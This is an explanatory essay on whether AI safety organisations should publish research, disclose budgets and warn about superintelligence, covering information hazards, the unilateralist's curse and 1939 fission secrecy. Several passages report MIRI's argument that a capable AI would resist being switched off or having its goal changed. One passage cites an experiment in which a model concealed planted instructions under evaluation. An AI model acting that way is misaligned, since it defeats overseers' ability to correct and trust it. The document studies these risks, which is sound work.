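# Should AI safety organisations work in the open? Publishing research, disclosing budgets and warning the public about superintelligence

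## Background: AI safety organisations and what they can disclose

AI safety organisations are the nonprofits, company teams, campaign groups and funders that work to prevent artificial intelligence from doing serious harm. Many of them worry most that somebody will build a machine far more capable than people and fail to control it. Each organisation has to decide whether to publish its research, whether to disclose its finances, and whether to say publicly or only in private how bad it thinks the situation is. Groups with much the same fear have made opposite choices. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California, has itself made opposite choices at different times.

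### Superintelligence, and why some researchers expect extinction

A superintelligence is an AI system far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual work. Definitions differ in scope. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) defines it as AI "vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks". The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, used "essentially all cognitive tasks" in its petition, the *Statement on Superintelligence*, but only "most" in the accompanying press release, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*. MIRI prefers the term artificial superintelligence (ASI) and adds economic and military ability. These differences matter little here, since every version describes a system that could out-plan the people trying to stop it. No such system exists yet. Artificial general intelligence (AGI),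 roughly a system that matches people across all kinds of intellectual work, is the nearer milestone.

MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) sets out for a general reader the argument that superintelligence would kill everyone. Its first claim is that AI progress will not stop at the human level. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and a developer can often enlarge an AI system by connecting more chips, whereas the width of the birth canal limited the size of the human brain. AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing itself, went from knowing nothing to beating any human in three days. An AI that is good at AI research could also improve its successors, which would then improve theirs, a loop that the mathematician I. J. Good called an "intelligence explosion".

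MIRI next argues that the long, difficult tasks companies want AI to do require a system to keep pursuing a result when something gets in the way. Its example is the chess program Stockfish, which changes its tactics at every move but never stops playing to win. A system can do this without feelings or desires. But being switched off or having its goal changed would hinder it in pursuing almost any goal, and more resources would help. A very capable system of this sort would therefore come into conflict with people unless its goal happened to be one they could live with.

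MIRI expects that a superintelligence would not pursue the goals its developers intended. Engineers train a modern AI system by automatically adjusting a neural network until its behaviour scores well, rather than by writing goals into it. They can infer little from a good score about what the network will pursue in new circumstances. MIRI compares this to natural selection, which favoured only reproduction but gave humans, among other things, a taste for sugar and fat. That taste led people to good nutrition until they invented junk food. Engineers ordinarily correct such errors through trial and error, but MIRI argues that the first serious failure with a superintelligence could leave no chance to try again.

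The argument depends heavily on the claim about wrong goals, which has less direct evidence behind it than the claim that machines can surpass people at particular tasks. MIRI cites a January 2024 experiment in which Anthropic, an AI company, trained a model with secret instructions that the model concealed under evaluation. The experiment is evidence that a model can hide a goal, but it is weaker evidence that training will produce a dangerous goal that nobody intended, because the researchers planted this one and MIRI itself describes the model's scheming as incompetent.

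*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) raises a different objection to the intelligence explosion. It argues that discovery depends on experiments, which take time, and that no amount of intelligence removes the delay. On this view, governments should restrict what AI systems may do and know rather than limit their intelligence. If the objection holds, AI systems would improve themselves more slowly. It is a weaker answer to the worry about AI systems' goals, which depends only on a system already being far more capable than its operators.

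People in the field express their fear as a probability, often called p(doom). MIRI reports that its research leadership would put the chance of extinction above 90% if governments do not respond aggressively and soon. Nate Soares, MIRI's president, put the chance of extinction within ten years above 50% in an interview of October 2026, but added that he does not think it inevitable, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Safety Leader Halts Retirement Savings* (2026). The two figures measure different things, since the first assumes an inadequate government response and the second covers only ten years. Estimates from across the field are even harder to compare. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that some people mean literal extinction and others mean the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control, and that nobody has a scientific way to determine the odds.

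Many informed people are less sure than MIRI. In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), Anthropic describes cases ranging from one in which existing safety techniques are largely sufficient to one in which the problem is essentially unsolvable, and does not pick among them. The second International AI Safety Report, by more than 100 experts, called the overall trajectory of AI "deeply uncertain", according to Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* (2026).

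### Alignment research and capabilities research

Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems reliably pursue the aims their builders intend. It has two parts. The first, outer alignment, is choosing a goal that would still be acceptable if a very powerful system carried it out literally. The second, inner alignment, is getting any chosen goal into the system at all, which MIRI regards as the more fundamental difficulty. AI safety is broader than alignment. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), for example, also covers risk assessment and ways to keep control of systems after their release.

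Capabilities research makes AI systems more powerful, whatever its effect on safety. Anthropic includes any work that makes systems generally better at tasks, such as making language models cheaper to run or improving the reinforcement learning algorithms used to train them.

Safety research and capabilities research overlap. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method in which people rate a model's answers and developers train the model towards the answers that people prefer. Researchers who wanted better-behaved systems worked on it, but it also made chatbots far more useful and so more profitable. People in the field still disagree about whether it was safety research. Anthropic says it was, and classes it as "alignment capabilities", meaning new methods for making models helpful, honest and harmless. It uses "alignment science" for work that tests whether such methods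 succeed. RLHF counts as safety research if work is classified by its purpose, but may not if it is classified by its effect. An organisation that promises to publish its safety work and withhold the rest has to decide case by case which work counts as safety.

### The kinds of organisation

MIRI comes up more often in this debate than any other organisation. Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others founded it in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, to bring about smarter-than-human AI sooner. By MIRI's account, Yudkowsky realised within about three years that such a machine would not automatically share human values, and the institute turned to alignment. It now works mainly on warning the public and on policy.

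For most of its history, MIRI was a research nonprofit that relied on donations and sold nothing. Forethought, which studies topics such as how to improve the character of AI systems, is a newer example. Campaign groups try to change public opinion and law. PauseAI gathers warnings from scientists and the heads of AI companies in *The extinction risk of superintelligent AI*, and the Future of Life Institute has collected 71,390 signatures for a prohibition on superintelligence. The categories overlap. MIRI, for example, employs both a communications team and researchers who draft treaty text, as Scher, Abecassis and colleagues did in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*.

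Evaluators test AI systems that others have built. In 2024, for instance, Apollo Research tested OpenAI's o1-preview model for deceptive behaviour, and OpenAI published the findings in its report on the model. An evaluator needs the developer's cooperation to test an unreleased system, so it may not be able to decide alone what to publish.

Several AI companies run their own safety teams. Anthropic, for example, has separate groups for alignment, interpretability (the study of how models work internally) and stress-testing its models. Unlike nonprofits, these companies have a commercial motive for secrecy, because their results may be valuable to competitors.

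Funders decide which of these groups can afford to exist. Some give directly, like the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which offered MIRI a $1.6 million matching grant in 2025. Others also vet organisations for donors. Forethought's *2025 Fundraiser* (2025) lists Longview and Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) as having evaluated Forethought and now recommending it.

### Four things an organisation can disclose

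"Openness" covers at least four separate decisions, and arguments about it often go wrong because the two sides have different ones in mind.

An organisation can publish or withhold technical results such as theorems, algorithms and experimental findings. Anthropic said in 2023 that it released safety research steadily but generally withheld capabilities research to avoid speeding up progress. It had also trained the first version of its model Claude in spring 2022 and chosen not to deploy it publicly at the time.

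Outsiders need evidence to judge whether a warning is right, but that evidence need not include technical secrets. *The Problem* draws its evidence from Go programs, evolution and published experiments, so a reader can dispute it without having seen any of MIRI's research. MIRI has not always explained its reasoning this fully. When Soares set out the institute's strategy in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* (2018), he told readers that he was trying to convey "what I believe, but not necessarily why".

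The finances an organisation can disclose include its income, donors, spending and reserves. During its December 2025 fundraiser, MIRI (2025) told prospective donors that it expected to have spent about $7.1 million that year and to hold $10 million in reserve. Its median projection for 2026 spending was $8 million, including $3.2 million for outreach and $2.3 million for research. An organisation can also name some donors and not others. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) named Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, as the source of a $10 million gift but left the donor of another $2.9 million anonymous.

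Finally, people can disclose their beliefs about the danger. Soares has made his very public. Gioino (2026), in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade*, reports that he has stopped saving for retirement. Jacob Coxon, who had researched the training of AI models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and accused the companies of "gambling with our lives", as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*. He could do this without publishing any of his research. Beliefs, too, can be disclosed in more than one version. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited scientists in AI, has said that if he were advising governments he would give a 10% chance of extinction within 20 years, but that he actually thinks the risk is above 50%.

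An organisation can combine these choices in almost any way, and MIRI has tried several combinations. Between 2013 and 2018 it published mathematical research and, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, cut back its outreach. In 2018 it decided to keep most new results internal. Yudkowsky still warned the public, publishing "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities" in 2022 and campaigning in the press the following year for a halt to advanced AI.

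### The two positions

The case for keeping research private starts with the difficulty of predicting where an idea will lead. MIRI illustrated this in 2018 with two pieces of mathematics. Interval arithmetic, which calculates with upper and lower bounds instead of single numbers, makes a computer's answers more trustworthy but no faster. If alignment research yields ideas like that, everyone should have them. Probability theory cannot sort photographs of cats by itself, but the people who invented machine learning relied on it throughout. If a real theory of how to direct powerful AI turns out to resemble probability theory, publishing it will help every developer, including the careless ones. Nobody can reliably tell in advance which kind of idea they have, and publication is irreversible, while an organisation that withholds a result can still release it later. Writing for outsiders also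 takes time that a group in a hurry does not have, and researchers at MIRI reported thinking more freely when they knew their ideas would stay private. On this argument, results should stay private until somebody can name a specific benefit to safety from releasing them.

The case for openness and public warning starts from the race between companies. The leading developers are trying to build superintelligence, alignment research is not on course to be ready in time, and unpublished research will not make them stop. Governments could stop them, but only by acting together, since a halt in one country would leave developers elsewhere free to continue. MIRI now argues along these lines that the world needs an international agreement and that officials and ordinary people must first understand why. Politicians will not take on a rich industry over a danger that their voters have never heard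 of. An organisation that asks for drastic action also owes the public its reasoning, its evidence and an account of its funding, so that nobody has to take the warning on trust. The people whose lives are at stake have a claim to be told and to have a say. The Future of Life Institute's petition reflects this claim by demanding a ban that would last until there is broad scientific consensus on safety and "strong public buy-in", neither of which can be obtained in secret.

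The two cases conflict less often than their supporters suggest, because the first is mostly about technical results and the second is mostly about beliefs, evidence and money. They do conflict when the best evidence for a warning is a technical result that could help someone build a dangerous system.

Six dates give the outline of how the debate developed:

- July 2000: Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins found the institute that later becomes MIRI.
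- November 2018: MIRI announces that most of its research will stay internal by default, which Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* reports as a break with computer science's tradition of openness.
- 2023: After the success of ChatGPT, senior researchers including Hinton sign a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, that ranks the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.
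- 2024: MIRI expands its communications team and starts a programme on the technical side of AI governance.
- September 2025: Yudkowsky and Soares publish *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for the general public; the Future of Life Institute's call for a prohibition follows in October.
- September 2026: Coxon resigns from Anthropic. That autumn, as MIRI records, heads of AI companies and over a thousand employees call for a possible slowdown of the industry.

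## Information hazards: how sharing a true result can do harm

The argument for keeping research private depends on the claim that a correct result, published with good intentions, can still do harm. The usual name for this problem comes from *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011), which defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may "cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". The paper sets aside false information, though that can do harm too.

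The definition is broad enough to include both bomb blueprints and a relative giving away the football score, so calling something an information hazard does little to settle what to do about it. Bostrom catalogued the ways knowledge can hurt people but did not try to weigh them against its benefits. He thought the best response was often to ignore the hazard, because a lack of knowledge can also be dangerous. Nonlinear, an organisation that summarised the writing on the subject, recommends the phrase "potential information hazard" when nobody has a specific reason to expect harm.

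### Kinds of hazard

Four of Bostrom's types of information hazard matter for AI research. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea without the details. A competent physicist who hears that a fission reaction could power a bomb may be able to work out the rest, and sometimes just showing that something can be done creates the hazard. In AI, the file of numbers that makes up a trained neural network would be data, and a better training method would be an idea. An organisation can lock up the file much more easily than it can contain the idea, because researchers carry the idea in their heads from job to job.

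An attention hazard arises when someone draws attention to a possibility that is already public. A person who wants to do harm has countless options to search through, and experts who discuss their worst fears narrow the search. A commenter on *Thoughts on The Weapon of Openness*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of Al-Qaeda, which started exploring bioterrorism after learning that the United States was worried about it. Warnings about superintelligence might likewise attract people who want to own one. Attempts at secrecy can also draw attention. Bostrom cites *Spycatcher*, a "rather dull" book by Peter Wright that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

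A signalling hazard comes from what a statement reveals about the person who makes it, whatever its content. In Bostrom's example, a serious academic who works on a subject that attracts cranks may lose standing. If enough able people avoid the subject for that reason, the research does not happen.

On internet forums, "infohazard" came to mean knowledge that hurts whoever learns it. *Don't use 'infohazard' for collectively destructive info* proposed a separate word for information that helps the average person who hears it but does harm if many people know it. The post considered "sociohazard" and "outfohazard" before settling on "exfohazard", which *Can knowledge hurt you* credits to Yudkowsky. A cheap way to train stronger AI would be an example, since each developer gains from it but everybody may lose. People use the word inconsistently. A commenter on *Publishing alignment research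 and infohazards* takes it to mean "information that should not be leaked", which would include any company's trade secrets.

The risk of information hazards is not a good excuse for hiding facts that merely make an organisation look bad. Bostrom does count embarrassment as an information hazard, and true news of a failed project or a wasted grant can drive away an organisation's donors. But that harm falls on the organisation, while donors and the public are usually better off knowing. An organisation that asks outsiders to accept secrecy for their own protection is claiming that publication would hurt *them*. An American executive order of 1982 made this distinction for government secrets. It forbade officials to classify information to hide lawbreaking or inefficiency, or to "prevent embarrassment to a person, organization or agency". Kantrowitz (1989), an engineer whose essay "The Weapon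 of Openness" attacks secrecy in military research, read the list of forbidden uses as a short guide to how secrecy corrupts.

### The decision to publish

An organisation with a finished result can compare what publication would gain with what it would cost. Let B be the expected benefit to safety, H the expected harm if the result reached people who would use it dangerously, and q the chance that those people would soon have it anyway. The organisation should publish if

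B > (1 − q) × H

The harm shrinks as q rises, because publication is not to blame for knowledge that would have spread without it.

The numbers in this example are invented. A team thinks its result has a 50% chance of speeding up safety research, which would do 20 units of good, so the expected benefit, B, is 10. It also thinks there is a 2% chance that the result would let a careless developer build something dangerous, which would do 1,000 units of harm, so the expected harm, H, is 20. It puts the chance that the developer would find the result unaided within a year at 70%. The discounted harm is therefore 0.3 × 20, or 6, which is less than B, so the team publishes. The table changes one estimate at a time.

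| Change to the estimates | Benefit | Discounted harm | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 6 | Publish |
| Chance of helping safety falls from 50% to 40% | 8 | 6 | Publish |
| Chance of rediscovery falls from 70% to 60% | 10 | 8 | Publish |
| Chance of serious harm rises from 2% to 10% | 10 | 30 | Withhold |

The chance of serious harm decides the answer, and the team should withhold the result if it exceeds about 3.3%. The table varies that estimate more than the others because people know much less about it. The team can use past papers to estimate how often such results help, and other laboratories' work to guess how soon those laboratories would catch up. It has no comparable evidence about a catastrophe that has never happened, so two sensible people could easily put the chance at 1% and 10%. They would reach opposite decisions, and the inequality can't settle which estimate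 is right, but it does show that their disagreement is about this probability.

It is also easy to misuse the discount for rediscovery by applying it only to the harm. If other people would soon find and publish the result, safety researchers would soon have it too, so publishing now only gives them the benefit sooner. Discounting both sides by 70% leaves a benefit of 3 against a harm of 6, so the team should withhold the result. The team may discount the harm alone if the developer would find the result and keep it secret, because outside safety researchers would then never see it.

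Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, object to part of the discount on other grounds. They accept allowing for the chance that an attacker may make the same discovery independently, but not for the chance that another research group is about to publish it. They would have researchers ask instead "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" If ten groups each publish because they expect the other nine to, their shared reasoning makes that expectation true. The rule makes most sense for groups that can expect each other to follow it. A group whose rivals will certainly ignore it gains little by keeping quiet alone, except perhaps some influence over what the field regards as normal.

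### The unilateralist's curse

Even if every group does this sum honestly, a field with many groups in it will release too much. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, explain why. Suppose that ten groups have found the same harmful result, and that each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The result stays private only if all ten judge correctly. With N groups and a chance p of error for each, the chance of at least one release is

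1 − (1 − p)^N = 1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 65%

With five groups it would be 41%, and with twenty, 88%.

Nobody in this example is selfish or biased. Bostrom and colleagues assume that each group's estimate equals the true value of releasing the result plus a random error, which is as likely to be positive as negative. The average of the ten estimates would probably be close to the truth, but the most optimistic group determines whether the result is released. A similar problem occurs in auctions, where the highest bidder is often someone who has overestimated what the item is worth. Economists call this the winner's curse.

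The 65% figure assumes that the groups' errors are independent. AI safety researchers read many of the same papers and talk to many of the same people, so their errors probably overlap. If all ten groups always made the same mistake, the chance of a release would be 10% again, and in a real field the chance is somewhere between the two figures. The curse can also be reversed when a plan needs everybody's cooperation, because the most pessimistic member can block it, as a single veto can block a resolution in the United Nations Security Council.

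As a remedy, Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which a group in this position should make itself less likely to act alone. One way is for the groups to share their data and reasoning before anyone decides. They may still disagree afterwards, and if the reasoning contains the hazardous result, sharing it is already a partial release.

Groups that cannot talk to each other can each set a higher bar for releasing a result. A careful group asks what the release would be worth if every other group had decided against it, because its own choice makes a difference only in that case. In the model, the bar rises quickly with the number of groups. With two groups, each should release the result only if its estimate of the release's value is at least 0.54 standard deviations above zero, and with four groups the threshold is a full standard deviation.

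The groups can also let a majority vote or an existing authority decide, and follow the decision even if they still disagree with it. Bostrom and colleagues call this "comply in action, defy in thought". American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they paused research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources. The pause lasted until scientists agreed on guidelines at a conference at Asilomar the following February. But it is not obvious who should vote. A vote among the groups that can release a result leans towards release, because it leaves out everyone who thought the research too dangerous to begin.

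Bostrom and colleagues themselves raise the worry that a principle against acting alone would have prevented many good acts. Their example is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents that revealed how hopeless the American position in Vietnam was. Most people with access to the papers presumably thought that nobody should leak them, so Ellsberg would have lost an imagined vote among his peers. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* emphasises their admission that history does not clearly support the principle. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the mavericks who turned out to be right better than the ones who did damage, and that Ellsberg might have won a vote that included outsiders. This second reply weakens the principle considerably, because anyone who wants to act alone can imagine an electorate that agrees.

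They are more convincing when they say that the principle helps only where the existing pressure to conform is weak. In a small field where a few funders support many of the groups, that pressure may already be strong, and a rule of deference could suppress sound work as well as hazardous work. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* adds that the curse affects only agents who take their own estimates at face value, so people are wrong to treat it as a general flaw in collective action. A group that allows for its own fallibility will already be more cautious.

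### When publication helps the defenders

How much harm a publication does depends partly on what potential victims can do with the same knowledge. Shevlane and Dafoe wrote about this after OpenAI held back the full version of its text generator GPT-2 in February 2019 and released it in stages, a practice it borrowed from computer security. Critics who wanted immediate release also appealed to computer security. Shevlane and Dafoe thought both sides had borrowed from that field too readily.

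Researchers who find a flaw in software usually tell the maker first and the public later. This works because a programmer can often write a fix within weeks, the fix removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding the flaw themselves, so keeping it secret protects people less than it seems to. Other fields lack these conditions. In 2003 a researcher showed how to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key to one of its doors. Building owners could not update their locks remotely, and the only complete remedy was to stop using master keys. Defenders gain almost nothing from published research on nuclear weapons, since a centrifuge design does not help anyone build a better shelter.

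Shevlane and Dafoe expected the weaknesses that AI exposes to be harder to patch than software flaws, as with locks, because people often misuse AI to exploit ordinary social habits. For example, criminals had recently faked a chief executive's voice over the telephone. People recognise each other by voice, and nobody can patch that or would want to. Detection is only a partial defence. In tests of Grover, a model that writes fake news articles, researchers used a detector to filter out the articles it could spot. The remaining ones were harder to catch unless the detector could train on many of them. Checking telephone calls for fake voices might require surveillance of the calls. Publication also helps defenders less when they are companies such as Facebook, which employ many AI researchers and could well make the discovery themselves.

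Publication most helps people who are skilled enough to use a result but not skilled enough to have found it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of ability the Goldilocks zone, and it differs for each part of a publication. A deep insight matters most to people just below the top of the field. Code helps less skilled people, who could not have rebuilt it from the paper, and a finished model helps those who could not afford to train one.

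They concluded, tentatively, that publishing AI research would do more to promote misuse than to prevent it in "a significant fraction of cases", and more often than in computer security. They left out the ordinary benefits of open science, so an organisation could accept their conclusion and still publish. They also had deliberate attackers in mind, whereas MIRI mostly fears developers who mean no harm. In an appendix, they suggest that the same framework could cover careless users, except that when the technology itself is defective, somebody can repair it, and it may make sense to delay publication until they have. On this reasoning, a published alignment method is more like a software patch than a tool for attackers, provided that developers use it.

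### Nuclear fission, 1939–1940

Physicists confronted most of these problems at once in 1939. Researchers had discovered in December 1938 that a neutron can split a uranium nucleus. If each split released enough new neutrons, they could split more nuclei in a chain reaction, which might make a bomb possible. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) describes how Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee who had worried about chain reactions since 1933, tried to keep further results from the dictatorships.

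Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, answered Leo Szilard's proposal for secrecy with "Nuts!" Both men thought they were being cautious, Fermi by playing down a remote possibility and Szilard by assuming that a chain reaction would work. On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris to suggest that publication might have to stop, and promised to send a cable if his colleagues agreed on anything. Fermi wrote to Joliot two days later and did not mention secrecy. Szilard sent no cable, and in March Joliot's team published evidence that fission releases neutrons.

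The Columbia physicists had the same result and had sent it to the journal *Physical Review* the day after German troops invaded what remained of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and his fellow refugee Edward Teller then pressed for secrecy. Fermi, who thought publication basic to scientific morality, went along with the majority and asked the journal to wait. Szilard's friends now offered Joliot a fuller scheme. Physicists would still send papers to journals, to record who had been first, but the journals would delay printing them while laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark exchanged manuscripts. Leading British physicists supported the plan, as did Niels Bohr, although he doubted that anyone could keep truly important results from military experts.

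The official American history, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, attributes Joliot's refusal to a letter that appeared in *Physical Review* because it had been sent in before all the Americans joined the pact. Weart found several more reasons. Joliot believed in the international fellowship of scientists. He did not believe that everybody would keep to the pact, and if others published first, his team might lose the money it needed to develop nuclear power. He also thought that copies of the withheld papers passing between four countries would reach Germany anyway.

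The French misjudged two of the quantities in the inequality. Like Fermi, they thought laboratories everywhere were hard at work on the question, but only the Columbia group was doing a similar experiment. They also thought a bomb was many years away, if anyone could build one at all. Weart considers them entirely correct about the bomb they had in mind, which needed tons of natural uranium. Nobody had yet discovered plutonium or seriously considered separating out a substantial quantity of the rare isotope uranium-235. Their estimate of the harm was reasonable given what they knew, but new discoveries overturned it within about a year. Several other groups had been willing to wait, but the French were not, and their refusal decided the matter for everyone, much as the unilateralist's curse would predict.

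Publication continued freely for about another year. In April 1940 the physicist Gregory Breit proposed a committee to control what American journals printed. Editors sent the committee papers they were unsure about publishing, and its members decided whether they should appear. Physicists complied, though no law required them to. The Smyth Report calls the arrangement "very successful in preventing publication".

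By spring 1940, anyone could read that fission releases two or three neutrons and that uranium-235 is the isotope to use. But physicists kept three discoveries from that spring out of print: carbon would slow the neutrons in a reactor, a reactor could make plutonium, and enough uranium-235 could be isolated for a bomb. The plutonium work led to the bomb that destroyed Nagasaki, and the uranium-235 work to the one that destroyed Hiroshima. Withholding the carbon result may also have slowed the German project. Walther Bothe measured how graphite absorbs neutrons and got a misleading answer, which left his colleagues with heavy water as their only option. A published American measurement would probably have exposed the mistake. It is hard to say how much time Germany lost as a result, because the two projects differed in many other ways.

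The Americans' silence also revealed information. In June 1940 two Soviet physicists reported in *Physical Review* that uranium occasionally splits without a neutron to set it off, and no American responded. According to the physicist Herbert York, the lack of response helped convince the Russians that the United States had a big secret project.

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, did not keep his silence either. He noticed in 1939 that a chain reaction was possible and vowed to tell nobody, but when war broke out he feared a German bomb and confided in colleagues. According to Bostrom et al., this started the British bomb project. Rotblat later decided that he had overestimated the German threat.

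Secrecy about fission research worked as well as it did in 1940 because few laboratories could do the experiments, nearly all important American physics papers passed through one editor's office, and the physicists had a common enemy. AI researchers can post a paper online without asking an editor. The physicists' silence also did not prevent the bomb, though it may have helped one side build it first, so the case offers limited reassurance to anyone who thinks superintelligence would kill everybody, whoever built it.

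### "The Weapon of Openness"

Bohr came to favour much more openness than Szilard had wanted. After officials briefed him on the Allied bomb project in 1943, he tried to persuade American and British leaders to tell the Soviet Union about it, and he later made his case in an open letter to the United Nations, as The Conversation's *Open science to fight big threats like the nuclear bomb* recounts. He feared that competing secret programmes would drive an arms race. Kantrowitz, who took his title from Bohr's remark that openness should be the best weapon of a democracy, defined openness as public access to the information needed for public decisions. He argued that in a long peacetime rivalry a country gains more from its own openness than its adversaries do.

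Kantrowitz argues mainly that secrecy makes errors harder to correct. Research advances when people try ideas and discard the wrong ones. Anyone can correct an ordinary error without embarrassing the powerful, but powerful people want to keep some "cherished" errors for reasons of prestige, politics or money. An outsider can attack a cherished error in a journal or at a meeting when the science is open, but in a secret project the dispute almost always becomes a test of political strength. Ambitious projects suffer most, because they depend most on finding out what does not work. Kantrowitz adds that secrecy corrupts, since people see colleagues use it to hide waste or win promotion and learn to do the same. Because this corruption takes time to spread, he thought that a new organisation with good people and an emergency to deal with could use secrecy effectively for a short while, and that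 this explained why it had worked in the Second World War.

Kantrowitz drew evidence from cryptography. A former director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the American government, had objected to open research in the field. The agency feared that a handful of mathematicians with no access to its secrets would show other countries that their codes were insecure. Kantrowitz pointed out that the NSA therefore expected a few people working in the open to find things that other governments' secret agencies would miss. If so, the NSA was probably missing things too.

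*Thoughts on The Weapon of Openness* is mostly sympathetic to Kantrowitz but complains that he gives few examples and cites even fewer sources. It also points out that private companies routinely develop products in secret without failing in the way he predicts. A commenter who favours more secrecy replies that the NSA likely discovered differential cryptanalysis, a technique for attacking ciphers, years before it appeared in the open literature. The commenter also sees no sign that the NSA or the big defence contractors got dramatically worse between the 1950s and the 1980s. Both writers accept that secrecy has drawbacks, and they come to agree that the main uncertainty is whether these get worse with time. If they do, an organisation can keep its research closed for a few years but should not make a habit of it. If they don't, it could continue for as long as the benefits outweigh the drawbacks.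 Neither writer has much evidence, partly because a secret organisation can hide its inefficiency.

Kantrowitz accepted some secrecy, such as hiding the positions of submarines. For the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American missile defence programme of the 1980s, he would have kept the designs of decoy warheads secret but paid for open research into how to tell decoys from real ones, so that the public could judge whether the defence was likely to work. An AI safety organisation could similarly withhold a particular method but publish enough of the science behind it for outsiders to catch mistakes.

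## Whether published safety research makes AI more dangerous

The physicists of 1940 kept quiet so that an enemy would not get a weapon. AI safety researchers who favour secrecy mostly worry that people in their own field might use a safety paper to build a more powerful system. This unintended help is called a capability externality.

### The argument for silence

The argument runs as follows:

1. Ideas that help people understand or direct AI systems often help them make the systems more powerful too.
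2. Many more people work on making AI powerful than on making it safe, and they have much more money.
3. Nobody can reliably foresee which ideas will help them.
4. Safety researchers should therefore keep their ideas private unless they have a good reason to publish.

Tamsin Leake, an alignment researcher, took an especially strict position in 2024, arguing that people should share ideas about AI only in private, with alignment researchers they trusted. Leake admitted that nobody had built a good way of doing this, but said that anyone without such a channel should keep quiet. Leake thought that hardly any research helps only alignment, because an alignment method implemented slightly wrong can still produce a dangerous system. Leake also did not accept that an idea was safe to share because it was minor or already in print, since a little extra attention could still help the wrong people.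 When a reader asked for exceptions, Leake named research on which goals to give an AI and fields such as decision theory, but warned that some of this could backfire too.

The conclusion also depends on silence doing less damage to safety research than it prevents elsewhere. Leake accepted that alignment researchers would make slower progress without publishing, but thought this was the lesser harm. Most of the researchers who replied disagreed. Some pointed out that useful capabilities ideas are hard to find, and that developers ignore most ideas until somebody has tested them. The valuable knowledge is which ideas work, and safety researchers rarely run the large experiments needed to find out. Others said that silence would deprive the field of outside criticism, newcomers and university support. Delaying superintelligence is also useful only if people make progress in the extra time.

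One reply argued for publishing on the grounds that far fewer researchers work on safety than on capabilities. If capabilities researchers outnumber safety researchers by more than ten to one, moving every safety researcher to capabilities work would speed that work up by less than 10%. If not publishing slowed safety research by half, the loss would be far larger.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who worked at OpenAI, had earlier suggested a way to do this sum, which *The Security Mindset, S-Risk and Publishing Prosaic Alignment Research* quotes. It needs three guesses. A is the share of AI researchers who work on safety, at most 10%. B is how much their work speeds up capabilities, compared with what the same people would achieve if they worked on capabilities directly, perhaps 10%. C is how much worse it is to speed up capabilities by a month than it is good to speed up safety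 research by a month, perhaps 10 times. The harm, as a fraction of the benefit, is then

A × B × C = 0.1 × 0.1 × 10 = 0.1

On these guesses, the side effects cancel a tenth of the good that safety research does, or a hundredth if safety researchers are only 1% of the field. With A at 10% and C at 10, the harm would equal the benefit only if B reached 100%, meaning that safety researchers helped capabilities as much by accident as they could on purpose.

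The sum's weakness is that B is an average. A field can produce a hundred harmless papers and one that changes the industry, and nobody can tell from the average which kind a given paper is. *The Security Mindset* tried to apply the sum to single publications and urged caution. Its author later endorsed the post less strongly, but still thought the analysis could be useful. The author also came to agree with Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, that people new to the field worry far too much about the harms of publishing. The sum is therefore an argument against a general rule of silence, but it leaves open whether some results are dangerous enough to withhold. The two results people mention most often are a training method and a discovery about how language models copy patterns.

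### Feedback training and ChatGPT

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts with a language model already trained to predict text. The model generates several answers to the same request, and people choose the one they prefer. Developers use these choices to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers people will like. They then adjust the first model, over many rounds of trial and error, so that the reward model scores its answers higher. People only have to recognise a good answer, which is often easier than writing one or defining "good" in code.

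Christiano began writing about the approach in 2015 and worked on it at OpenAI from 2017. He saw it as a first step towards supervising systems whose work people cannot easily judge. His colleagues finished a first version for language models in 2019, and OpenAI later used the method in its products. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January 2023.

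In January 2023 Christiano defended research on RLHF against the charge that it had done more harm than good. He argued that researchers cannot make much progress on harder alignment problems until they have tried the basic solution and seen it fail. He also argued that developers would have adopted RLHF anyway once it became profitable, and that training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well. He thought that holding back useful methods could make later progress more sudden, because people would underestimate the models until somebody discovered what they could do.

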